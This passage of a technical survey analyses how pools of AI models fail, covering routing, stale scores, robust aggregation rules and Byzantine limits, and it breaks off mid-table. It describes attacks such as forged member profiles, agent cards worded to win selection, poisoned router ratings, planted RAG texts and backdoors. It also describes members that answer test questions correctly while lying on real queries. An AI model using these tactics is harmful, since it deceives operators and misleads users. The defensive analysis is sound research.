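Real selectors also fall short of the ideal when only a few models can answer a query correctly. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on a common set of 33 models and 21 datasets. In a pool of 20 small models, the leading methods performed about equally well, and all came close to a simple rule that sends each dataset to the model with the best score on it. These methods seem to have learned mostly coarse differences, such as mathematics versus coding. On the 12% of queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, the routing method *The Avengers* picked a correct model only 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for picking at random.

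Coarse scores undermine the formula *f*ʳ less than they may seem to, because an untrained member is bad at everything and even a coarse score is enough to demote it. But coarse scores can't find the one sound member that happens to be right about a particular hard question. A real performance curve therefore starts well below what perfect selection would allow, but untrained members need not lower it much until few sound specialists remain.

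### Members that the selector never consults

Retrieval gives further protection, even with subject keys. As long as the selector still recognises the subject, a medical question retrieves medical keys, so members trained on law or poetry don't affect the answer, whether or not they work. When Jang and colleagues added eight members for new tasks to their pool, accuracy on the old tasks stayed at 57.7%.

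Evidence on a larger scale comes from a related problem, in which one model draws on many documents. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, have a language model read each retrieved document separately. Each reading then proposes the next word of the answer. If *s*ₖ is the score a word gets after the model has read document *k*, and *s*₀ its score without any document, the adjusted score is

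$$\hat{s}_k = (1+\beta)\,s_k - \beta\,s_0 + 2.5\,\log r_k,$$

where *r*ₖ, between 0 and 1, measures the document's relevance to the question, and *β* sets how strongly the method favors words that the document makes more likely. The word with the highest adjusted score in any reading wins. The last term holds back irrelevant documents. One with a relevance of 0.1 starts about 5.5 points behind one with a relevance of 0.9, so its favorite word rarely wins.

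When Corallo and Papotti raised the number of documents from 8 to 128, accuracy stayed at about 85% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and between 63% and 65% on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining several documents. Without the relevance term, accuracy fell to 52% on Natural Questions and 46% on HotpotQA, so the relevance scores kept the extra documents from harming accuracy.

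The "experts" in this study are documents read by one model, so the result applies to pools of models only by analogy. The extra documents were also less relevant to the question, but nobody had planted false ones. Relevance measures whether a document is on topic, so a false document about warfarin is as relevant as a true one.

The protection also doesn't cover members that work on the same subject. *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of routing among up to seven small models, found that accuracy typically peaked with three or four. Further models sometimes had the right answer when the others didn't, so accuracy would have kept rising with perfect selection. But they also gave wrong answers consistently, which made the right ones harder to pick out.

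### Selection needs members that differ

Choosing carefully between two members gains nothing if they are equally good at everything. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration*, by Panahazari, Khan and Aeron (2026), gives a small example in which the members differ. The task is to restore missing text in documents that mix prose and code. One small model learns prose and another learns code, and the method estimates how much weight to give each model at each position.

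The researchers trained two such pairs, changing only the random seed. In one pair, each model became clearly better at its own kind of text. The method then favored the right model at 92% of positions and restored 36.2% of the missing characters, compared with 33.9% for the better model alone. In the other pair the models did not specialise. The method favored the model trained on the local kind of text at 51% of positions, about what a coin toss would give, and restored 44.9%, compared with 44.7% for the better model alone. (The higher scores reflect a stronger code model in that pair.)

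With the unspecialised pair, selecting by subject key worked less well than giving both models equal weight everywhere. A router that was given the true label of every position, and always sent prose to the prose model and code to the code model, restored only 32.6%, compared with 41.0% for equal weighting. The labels were correct but no longer indicated which model was better.

Panahazari and colleagues recommend running every model on every kind of text before use to confirm that each does best on its own kind. The unspecialised pair failed this check, but so did a pair of off-the-shelf models with 7 billion parameters, and the method still favoured the right one of those at 95% of positions. Two training runs are also too few to show how often specialisation fails, as the researchers note, so a failed check is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the method will favour the wrong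 model.

Differences between members also affect how consistently a selector chooses. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) measured whether routers keep the same choice when a query is reworded or contains a typo. On one benchmark, restricting the pool to the models that behaved most differently made nearest-neighbour routers much more consistent. On another, where the models were less clearly separated, it helped little, and the router that relied on a single neighbour got worse.

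But strong specialisation reduces redundancy. In the pool that Wang and colleagues used, one model scored 61.7% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the next best scored 15.0%. Selecting that one model greatly improves accuracy, but if it broke, no selector could find a comparable replacement among the remaining nine, because *r* is effectively 1 for this kind of question.

### Scores that go stale

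A score records how a member performed on the day of the test. *ParetoBandit* (2026) points out that providers silently update the models behind their services, so a member can change while its name and address stay the same. Moslem and Kelleher list staleness and shifts in the kinds of questions users ask among the main ways routers fail, and they found that few of the methods they surveyed had been tested under such a shift. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) adds that a router that looks accurate on average in past data can still send requests to the wrong models after a change.

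Until the next test, a stale score has the same weakness as a subject key, because the selector goes on trusting a member that no longer works. Suppose a fraction *f* of the members had failed before the last test, which caught them all, and a fraction *g* of the rest have failed since. With *r* specialists per subject, the share of queries that go to a broken member is

$$f^{\,r} + (1-f^{\,r})\,g.$$

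For *r* = 10, *f* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.05, that is about 5.1%. The 50% that failed before the test account for only 0.1 percentage points, and the 5% that failed afterwards account for the rest. Adding specialists doesn't help with these later failures, just as it doesn't help with shared ones.

More frequent testing lowers *g*. If 1% of working members break each week and the operator retests every ten weeks, *g* averages about 5% and reaches nearly 10% just before each test. Weekly tests would keep it at or below 1%. When the member that leads a cluster breaks, every query in that cluster gets a bad answer until the next test, even if nine working specialists are available. A system that updates its scores from its answers during use can detect the failure sooner.

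## How an adversarial member gets itself selected

Broken uploads, bad fine-tunes and stale scores can occur anywhere in the pool, but an attacker can choose where to attack. To control the answers on one subject, an attacker needs only the few slots that the selector fills for that subject, even if every other member is sound.

### Six members in a thousand

Suppose a pool has 1,000 members, ten for each of 100 subjects, and all ten vote on every question in their subject. Six hostile members in the same subject that agree on a false answer win every vote there, though they make up 0.6% of the pool. If each subject receives 1% of the queries, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and the operator may not notice.

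Random corruption would have to reach about half the pool to do the same. At *f* = 0.5, a given subject has at least six corrupted members 38% of the time, and the chance passes 50% at about *f* = 0.55. Less corruption is needed to capture at least one of the 100 subjects. At *f* = 0.2, there is a 47% chance that one or more have a corrupted majority. If exactly six members fail at random, the chance that all six belong to the same subject is about one in 65 billion.

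The attacker often needs fewer than six colluders. If five members collude and the other five are sound, each independently right 80% of the time, at least one sound member errs in 67% of votes, and the colluders win those votes outright. If the selector consults only the few members whose keys lie closest to the query, the attacker needs only a majority of those.

Covering more subjects makes the pool larger without making any subject safer. If each of *s* subjects has ten members, an adversary needs to corrupt a share of 0.6/*s* of the pool to capture one subject. In a pool of 10,000 members covering 1,000 subjects, that is 0.06%, or six members.

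In *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025) study machines, such as drones, that learn to control themselves by pooling their measurements. Their method sorts the machines into clusters with similar dynamics and combines updates within each cluster. Its guarantee requires the same condition, an honest majority, in every cluster. If a cluster lacks one, no method can recover its true model, however many honest machines the other clusters contain.

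In this method each machine works out its own cluster and reports it, so hostile machines could all claim the same one. Fallah and colleagues leave that case to future work and suggest some random clustering at the start to keep attackers from gathering in one cluster. But in a pool of specialists, random assignment would also send medical questions to members trained on law.

### A few texts among millions

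The best-studied version of this attack targets documents instead of models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up the texts closest to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The system finds these texts by comparing embeddings, the same way retrieval-based selection chooses members.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per target question in a database of 2,681,468 texts. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions, although the texts planted for any one question made up about 0.0002% of the database. A planted text must rank among the closest to the question and lead the model to the false answer. An adversarial member has to do much the same, first getting selected and then swaying the combiner.

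In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a system that retrieves five texts per question. The planted texts made up 91% of the retrieved texts, and the attack succeeded on 72.6% of questions. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each shortlisted text together, cut those figures to 24% and 34.8%. The reranker, which the researchers had trained only on harmless examples, helped because a text built to match a question's embedding often reads like a poor answer.

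The protection failed when the researchers adapted the planted texts to the reranker's preferences, which raised the attack's success rate to 72.2%. A single planted text per question still succeeded 58.6% of the time, and 31.6% of the time on another dataset. Two earlier defences reduced the full attack's success rate to 69.2% and 48.0%, but increased the time needed for 100 queries from 3.4 minutes to 25 and 17 minutes, respectively.

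*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of coordination among the retrieved texts. Texts written to support the same false answer tend to have very similar embeddings, so the method retrieves ten texts instead of five, groups similar ones, and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. In a test with three planted texts, retrieving ten texts without deleting any lowered the attack's success rate only from 76% to 74%, while the full method lowered it to 3%.

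This defence can also delete correct passages that agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean database, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker who knew the method and spread the planted texts out still succeeded 23% of the time. A rule that deletes only groups of three or more also can't catch a single planted text, and the attack on the reranker needed only one.

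An operator can test a candidate model before admitting it to a pool, which gives pools of models an advantage over collections of documents. The operator loses this advantage if the selector relies on the model's own description instead.

### Profiles that contributors write

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents, each agent has a card listing its skills, and an orchestrating model uses the cards to assign work. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) classifies the ways to abuse these cards. Attackers can word a card so that the orchestrator is more likely to choose their agent, or list skills that don't fit the agent's purpose. They can also word a card to influence the automated judges that vet it, so screening cards with another language model isn't a reliable defense.

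Wording alone can greatly change which tools a selector chooses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, edited the descriptions of software tools that language models can call. With certain edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tools more than ten times as often as competing tools with the original descriptions.

In the master's thesis *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Mu calls the attack on a whole system "routing hijacking." In the main experiment, 20 clients hold private document collections, and a server sends each query to the clients whose profiles match it best. A profile is the average embedding of a client's documents, which the server can't inspect. One hostile client computed its profile from 100 outside passages about physics. It was the top choice for 27% of physics queries and among the top three for 82%. Random selection would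 have given 5% and 15%.

The forger beat honest clients more often when their collections covered several subjects. It ranked first on 80% of physics queries in that case, and on 31% when each honest client covered only one subject. A profile that averages documents from several subjects isn't close to any of those subjects, so a forged profile devoted to physics matches physics queries better. Giving each client several averages, one per group of similar documents, reduced the forger's first-place rate from 80% to 58%. Encrypting the profiles made no difference, because the encrypted scores ranked the clients in the same order.

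Other kinds of router were also vulnerable. With a trained neural router, a single forger ranked first on only 2.3% of queries but reached the top three on 21.7%. A prompted router, which judged 160 sources by their written descriptions, was much easier to fool. When three hostile sources (1.9% of the pool) simply claimed to cover everything, one of them ranked first on 73% of queries.

Mu tried three defences from distributed learning that discard or adjust unusual profiles. All three failed when the honest clients were specialists, because a specialist's profile is unusual too. Two of them pull extreme values towards the middle, which altered the honest profiles more than the forged one and slightly increased the hijacking. The third, which discards outlying profiles, worked perfectly when all honest clients had similar mixed collections, until the attacker blended enough general material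 into the forgery.

The better remedy is for the operator to measure what each member delivers. Mu had the server lower a client's standing whenever its documents matched the query worse than the median of the clients consulted. After a warm-up of 50 queries the hijacking stopped, and the forger took first place on 3.2% of 500 queries instead of 29.8%. But this forger was easy to catch because it held no physics documents. False documents about physics would have matched the queries well, and checking whether a document is true takes much more work than checking whether it matches a query.

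The warm-up also lets the adversary hijack queries, about 16 in this case. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) argues that no amount of later monitoring can fully repair a network that has admitted an illegitimate participant. Testing before admission avoids the warm-up, but it delays honest newcomers and requires graded questions in every subject. In the pool of 1,000, a test of 20 questions per subject requires 2,000 questions and produces 20,000 answers to grade.

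### Poisoned ratings

Many operators avoid that work by training the router on public ratings, often from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers. Anyone can submit ratings there, including someone who wants to influence the router.

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, poisoned the training data of routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. They added a meaningless phrase to 10% of the simple queries and labeled those queries as needing the strong model. After training, a router made from a fine-tuned language model sent simple queries containing the phrase to the strong model 98% of the time, and a smaller learned router did so 86% of the time. Both routers lost less than 5% of their accuracy on ordinary queries, so a routine check could easily have missed the change.

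A similarity-based router, which looks up similar past queries, was almost immune. The phrase changed its choice in 0% of cases, and a longer phrase changed it in 1.3%. The router has no trained parameters that could link the phrase to a model.

That immunity probably doesn't extend to every kind of false rating. Lin and colleagues tested an attack that used a hidden phrase to waste the operator's money. An attacker who wants a hostile member to answer questions about warfarin could instead submit many false ratings for such questions. A router that relies on similar past queries would then find those ratings, for the same reason that planted texts reach the top of a document search.

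A router can also learn crude rules from ratings that nobody has tampered with. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested three routers trained on preferences and two commercial ones, and found that they often chose a model by the query's category. One router sent every coding and mathematics query, even simple ones, to the strongest model, and sent attempts to bypass safety rules to weaker models.

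Grading members on the operator's own questions keeps outsiders from influencing the scores. This works best when answers are clearly right or wrong. To grade writing style or advice, the operator would have to pay trusted raters or limit each public rater's influence, and a limit does little if one person can open many accounts.

### Members that behave well during tests

A contributor who hosts a member on their own servers can record every test question it receives. If the operator reuses the questions, the contributor can prepare correct answers to them and make the member respond however they choose to everything else. The member would then pass the test even if the pass mark stops 99.9% of guessers.

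The remedy is to keep the test questions secret, replace them often, and mix them with real queries so that they don't stand out. In the pool of 1,000, replacing all 2,000 questions every week would take 104,000 new questions a year. The operator also pays for answers that no user needs.

Even perfectly hidden tests take a long time to expose a member that rarely gives deliberately false answers. Suppose a member with 80% accuracy deliberately gives a false answer to one query in 20, chosen at random. Its accuracy falls to 76%. It takes about 900 test questions to detect that drop 90% of the time while wrongly flagging only 5% of uncorrupted members. If one query in 100 is a hidden test, the member will have handled about 90,000 queries by then and given deliberately false answers to about 4,500 of them.

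A backdoor is even harder to find. It is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so normal evaluations can miss it, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. If the trigger occurs naturally in one query in 1,000, a test of 20 representative questions has a 2% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 questions. If only the attacker knows the phrase, random testing will practically never find the backdoor, but the backdoor will also do nothing until somebody gets the phrase into a query.

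An honest contributor can submit a compromised model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that developers depend on third-party data and model checkpoints, in which an adversary can plant a backdoor. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, the number of poisoned samples needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models grow, so a larger model gives little extra protection.

### Queries whose wording changes the choice

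An attacker can influence the query instead of the members or their scores. Users often paste in emails or web pages that somebody else wrote, and in some systems one model rewrites a request before another answers it. A few added words may be enough to send the query to a different member.

Lin and colleagues put generic opening phrases in front of simple questions, without using knowledge of the router's design. The router built from a fine-tuned language model then sent 69% of the questions to the strong model, the smaller learned router sent 37%, and the untrained router sent 30%.

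Innocent rewording of queries can have the same effect. *When is Routing Meaningful?* built artificial pools in which each expert always succeeded in its own field and always failed outside it. Nearest-neighbour routers, which also look up similar past queries, were very accurate on the original queries, but their accuracy fell almost to random choice on reworded ones. A prompted router was less accurate on the original queries, but rewording lowered its accuracy by less than five percentage points in the pool of 15 subject experts. The sharp boundaries between these experts probably exaggerate the problem, since real specialists' abilities overlap.

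The prompted router is steadier than the nearest-neighbour router, but with 11 real models it still kept its choice for only about 60% of rewordings, and a typo changed its choice about as often as a complete paraphrase did. Steadiness also doesn't protect against false descriptions, as shown by the three sources falsely described as covering everything. An operator who replaces a nearest-neighbour router with a prompted one may make routing less sensitive to how the query is worded but more sensitive to how members describe themselves.

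The operator could reword each query several times and take the most common choice, though this requires running the selector several times. This should reduce accidental changes, but it would do little against entries that match the query's meaning. When Yang, Liang and colleagues paraphrased queries before retrieval, their attack's success rate fell only from 72.2% to 63.8%.

### Consulting more members

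Consulting several members gives the attacker more places to fill, although it also seems the natural protection against the many ways that selecting one can go wrong. Mu tested this with 20 clients, including three forgers that supplied false documents to the language model writing the answer. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Clients consulted | Queries that reached a forger | False answers among those | False answers among all queries |
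|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 67% | 8% |
| 2 | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| 3 | 26% | 31% | 8% |

Honest documents made each hijack less harmful, but hijacks became more common, and the two effects cancelled out. The test had only 100 queries, so the exact cancellation is partly luck. In this test, one model read all the documents together. Hijacking a majority vote among three separate members would have required two forgers in the same consulted set, but each extra member would have had to generate another answer.

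Consulting more members works better with a limit on entries per supplier, because an attacker who can register any number of members will simply register two. If each supplier may fill only one place in a consulted set of five, an attacker needs three supplier identities to hold a majority. In the pool of 1,000, a limit of one entry per supplier in each subject would raise the number of identities needed for a majority among the ten from one to six.

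Such limits require the operator to verify who the suppliers are, which excludes anonymous contributors and still won't stop someone willing to set up six companies. They also reduce accuracy when one honest supplier makes the three best medical models and the system may consult only one of them. And they don't protect against a backdoor in a popular base model, which could reach members from many honest suppliers, so the operator would also need to limit how many consulted members share a base model.

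## Combining answers when some are false

Some false answers will reach the combiner however carefully an operator chooses the consulted set. When members choose among fixed options, a plurality vote can tolerate false answers up to the thresholds derived earlier. Members also report numbers, such as a dose, a forecast or a probability, and averaging these can badly mislead the operator.

Suppose seven members estimate the right dose of a drug in milligrams. Five are sound and report 9.5, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, which average 10.0. The other two are hostile and report 1,000. The mean of all seven reports is about 293, but the median, the middle value in order, is 10.2. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest reports and averages the other three is also 10.2. If the two hostile members each reported a million instead, the mean would rise to about 286,000, while the median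 and trimmed mean would stay at 10.2. But if four of the seven members report 1,000, the median is 1,000, and so is a trimmed mean that drops three reports from each end.

The breakdown point of a combining rule is the largest share of false reports at which its error stays bounded. This share is zero for the mean and just under one half for the median.

Research on such rules mostly concerns the training of models and uses different notation from the earlier sections. This section follows that notation, so *n* is the number of reports and *f* is the number of liars, meaning participants that may report anything, whether through malice or a fault. The corrupted fraction, *f*/*n*, covers only the reports that reach the combiner, so it corresponds to the consulted share, not the share of the whole pool.

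### Rules that resist outliers

In distributed training, several participants improve one shared model while keeping their data to themselves. In each round, every participant computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the parameters to reduce the model's errors on that participant's data. A server combines the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round.

The server usually combines gradients by averaging them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single corrupted component with access to the other gradients can set the average to any value. If six sound gradients add up to 60, the corrupted component can make the mean of all seven 50 by reporting 290. Weighting the gradients doesn't help unless the server knows which component's weight to set to zero.

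The median and the trimmed mean extend easily to lists of numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) describes versions in which the server handles each position in the list separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each position. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values in each position and averages the rest. Treating positions separately can produce a list unlike any member's report. For example, if three members each put all their probability on a different option, the coordinate-wise median gives every option a probability of zero.

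The geometric median treats each report as a single point in space. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - x_i \rVert .$$

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean, where a distant report pulls harder than a near one. With plain distances, every report pulls equally hard. At a point far from all the sound reports, those reports pull back in nearly the same direction, so the false reports can't overcome them as long as they are fewer than half.

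Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the submitted reports. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) A simpler rule of this kind would pick the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluders can defeat it. In the dosing example, one of them reports 1,000 and the other reports 175, which is then the mean of all seven reports. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule picks 175. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant reports:

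1. For each report, find the *n* − *f* − 2 other reports closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the report's score.
3. Return the report with the lowest score.

With seven reports, two of them false, each report has three neighbours. The report of 10.1 has the lowest score, 0.09, and is chosen, while the report of 175 scores over 80,000. A false report can't fill its list of neighbours with other false reports, because there are at most *f* − 1 of them, so it gets a good score only if it is close to some sound reports.

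The guarantee for Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so it allows at most one false report among five, two among seven, and 48 among 100. The median tolerates one more in each case. Blanchard and colleagues also assumed that the sound participants draw their data from the same source and that their gradients aren't too noisy.

Both Krum and the trimmed mean need a value for *f*, which the operator usually has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses rules that use an estimate in place of the true number. In the dosing example, an operator who expects only one liar and trims one report from each end keeps one of the reports of 1,000 and gets about 208. Guessing too high can be just as bad. If an operator using Krum assumes four liars, which is more than its condition allows, Krum scores each report by its distance to only its nearest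 neighbour. The two reports of 1,000 are identical, so they both get the best possible score, zero, and Krum outputs 1,000.

### How much error remains

A robust rule limits the liars' influence without removing it. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure what is left with a coefficient *κ*. If *S* is the set of sound reports and *x̄*ₛ their mean, a rule *F* has coefficient *κ* when, whatever the liars send,

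$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar x_S \rVert^2 .$$

The squared error is at most *κ* times the variance of the sound reports, so the more closely those reports agree, the less error false reports can cause. If the sound reports are all the same, the result is exact.

The table gives *κ* for each rule, leaving out constant factors, with *u* = *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

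| Rule | *κ* |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | *u*(1 + *u*) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + *u*)² |
| Geometric median | (1 + *u*)² |
| Krum | 1 + *u* |
| Lower limit for any rule | *u* |

The value of *u* is 0.125 when 10% of the reports are false, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. So even the best possible rule gets worse at an increasing rate as the share of false reports approaches one half.

With no corrupted components, *u* is zero and so is the trimmed mean's coefficient, but the coefficients of the other three rules stay near 1. This is because a rule that returns a middle or typical report loses information even then.

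Allouah and colleagues reduce this loss with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each report with the average of the *n* − *f* reports closest to it, including itself. In the dosing example, all five sound reports become 10.0 and the two false ones become about 406. The median is then 10.0, the exact mean of the sound reports, instead of 10.2. Mixing generally reduces *κ* to the order of *f*/*n*, provided clearly fewer than half of the reports are false.

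### The limits of one half and one third

When half or more of the members are corrupted, no rule that uses only their reports can guarantee an answer close to the truth. Suppose three members report 10 and three report 1,000. Either group could be the sound one, but the combiner receives the same six numbers in both cases, so it must give the same output. That output is at least 495 away from the truth in one of the cases, and corrupted members can make the error arbitrarily large by reporting more extreme values. Overcoming this limit requires outside evidence, such as feedback on earlier answers.

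This argument assumes a trusted combiner that receives one report from each member. If the members have to reach agreement among themselves, a liar can also tell different members different things. Suppose member A tells B that a drug is safe and tells C that it is dangerous. When B and C compare what A told them, C reports that A called the drug dangerous. B would hear the same thing if A had told both of them the drug was safe and C were lying, so B can't tell whether A or C is the liar.

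Robert Shostak, Marshall Pease and Leslie Lamport proved around 1980 that when *f* of *n* participants may lie and messages are unsigned, the sound participants can be guaranteed to agree only if *n* > 3*f*. More than two thirds of the participants must therefore be sound, so tolerating one liar takes four participants and tolerating two takes seven. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, a participant can show the others what a liar signed. This exposes a liar who sends conflicting messages, and the one-third limit no longer applies.

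Successful agreement guarantees only that the uncorrupted members end up with the same answer. That answer may be false, because a corrupted member can send everyone the same false claim without breaking the protocol. Most pools of models have a central server, and the relevant limit for these is half the members. In the decentralised training that Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues study, each participant combines its neighbours' reports, so a few corrupted participants can control one neighbourhood, just as six colluding models could control one subject in the pool of 1,000.

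### When sound members differ

All these limits become tighter when sound participants have good reasons to disagree, as specialists do. The central result comes from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They describe disagreement with two numbers, *G* and *B*. Let *H* be the set of sound participants, ∇*L*ᵢ(*θ*) the gradient of participant *i* when the model has parameters *θ*, and ∇*L*_H(*θ*) the average of the sound gradients. The participants satisfy (*G*, *B*)-dissimilarity if, for every *θ*,

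$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the spread of the sound gradients. *G* limits the spread that remains at the best compromise model, where the average gradient is zero. *B* limits how fast the spread can grow as the model moves away from that compromise.

A simple case shows how *B* relates to specialisation. Suppose only a share *p* of the sound participants have data that bear on a certain parameter. These informed participants propose a change of size *θ*, and the others propose no change. The average proposal is *pθ* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*θ*², so *B*² = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If everybody is informed, *B* is 0. If half are, *B* is 1, and if a fifth are, *B* is 2. Allouah and colleagues show why *B* is necessary using two participants, one of them uninformed. The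 variance is then *θ*²/4, which has no limit as *θ* grows, so no fixed cap on disagreement holds even for fitting a straight line to data.

They then proved that no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The breakdown point is one half for *B* = 0, one third for *B* = 1 and one sixth for *B* = 2. Below that point, the guaranteed error *ε*, meaning the loss in excess of the best compromise model's, can't be smaller than

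$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\varphi}{1-(2+B^2)\,\varphi},$$

where *φ* = *f*/*n* is the share of liars and *μ* measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. The table shows how the second factor grows.

| Share of liars | *B* = 0 | *B* = 1 | *B* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.5 | no limit |
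| 30% | 0.75 | 3 | no limit |
| 40% | 2 | no limit | no limit |

With few liars, the three columns hardly differ. At 15% liars, the minimum error for *B* = 2 is seven times that for *B* = 0, and at one sixth it is unbounded. A degradation curve for very different participants can therefore start out as flat as the others but collapse at a much lower share of liars.

The proof again compares two scenarios in which the server receives the same reports. Take six participants, one of them a liar. One participant's data favour a parameter value of *z*, another's favour 0, and the data of the other four barely depend on the parameter. If the participant favouring 0 is the liar, the best value for the sound participants is close to *z*, and if the participant favouring *z* is the liar, the best value is 0. Since the server can't tell which case it is in, any method is off by about *z*/2 or more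 in one of them. *z* can be huge because the other four participants' data provide little evidence against it. One liar in six, the breakdown point for *B* = 2, can therefore cause a huge error.

In the simple case with a share *p* of informed participants, substituting *B*² = (1 − *p*)/*p* turns the condition into

$$f < p\,(n-f).$$

The right side is the number of sound participants who are informed. So there must be fewer liars than sound specialists on the point in question, however many sound participants there are in total. This is the redundancy *r* of the earlier sections in another form. A perfect selector needs only one surviving specialist, but a combiner that can't tell who is lying needs more surviving specialists than liars.

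Allouah and colleagues checked the theory on images of handwritten digits. Ten sound participants each held images of only one digit, and between one and nine liars reported reversed gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed once there were four liars, just over a quarter of the participants, even with nearest neighbour mixing. In a line-fitting task, a robust method tolerated three liars alongside seven sound participants that held a single data point each, so differences between participants' data don't always cause an early collapse. A method can reach the breakdown point if its rule has the best possible *κ*, but known rules only come within a constant factor of that *κ* and may fail somewhat sooner.

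Most later work is about where *B* comes from. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates the limit as a critical fraction and bounds *B* by how similar the curvature of the participants' losses is. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses the same measure of disagreement when participants estimate their gradients from random samples of data. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) again derives the minimum error from two problems that have different solutions but for which a robust rule gives the same result.

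The most optimistic follow-up is Toso, Anderson and colleagues' *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026). For regression, they derive *B*² from the data instead of assuming a value, and find that it shrinks in proportion to 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the number of fresh examples each participant uses per round. With enough data, the extra limit disappears and the system can tolerate any share of corrupted participants below one half. The remaining error is proportional to *κ* and to the real differences between the sound participants' best models.

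That result requires the sound participants to see the same kinds of inputs and to differ only in how outputs depend on those inputs, but specialists usually see different inputs. In the example of the informed share *p*, the uninformed participants have no data on the parameter, and more examples of what they already see won't provide any. The result therefore applies better to a pool of similar members trained on noisy data than to a pool of specialists such as doctors, lawyers and poets.

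*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies participants that see different things. Its agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and in one version each agent encounters only some of the possible situations. The method's guarantee then requires enough redundancy among the agents informed about each combination of situation and action. When every agent sees everything, the method tolerates any share of lying agents below one half. The harm they do falls as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the amount of data per agent, so four times the data halves the harm. Maity and Mitra also proved that no method can make the harm fall substantially faster.

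### From gradients to answers

Small errors are more dangerous in a pool that answers questions than in a training run. A slightly wrong gradient still moves the model in roughly the right direction, but an answer is often a choice between options, and a tiny shift can change which option ranks first.

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three sound members and three options. The members' average probabilities are ½, ½ − *ε* and *ε*, where *ε* is a small number. A robust rule might return ½ − *ε*, ½ and *ε*. Each of these is within *ε* of the true average, but the second option now wins instead of the first.

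They also proved when this can't happen. If the combiner uses the trimmed mean, liars can change the choice only if the first option's lead over the second, in the average of all members' uncorrupted answers, is less than

$$\frac{2\sigma\,\bigl(\sqrt{f}+\sqrt{\kappa n}\bigr)}{\sqrt{n-f}},$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of those answers on the option they disagree about most. With 17 members, the lead has to be about 1.8*σ* to be safe from one liar and 5.6*σ* to be safe from four. If *σ* is 0.1, four liars can't overturn a lead of 56 percentage points. A smaller lead may survive too, but without a guarantee. Agreement among the sound members and a clear favourite both make a pool harder to corrupt, which fits the earlier finding that hard questions are easier to sabotage.

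Dhasade and colleagues tested several combiners on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, with 17 members trained on different shares of the data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across six kinds of attack in which four of the 17 members give false answers.

| Combiner | No liars, moderately different members | No liars, very different members | Four liars, very different members |
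|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.4 | 77.9 | 25.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.1 | 74.0 | 32.5 |
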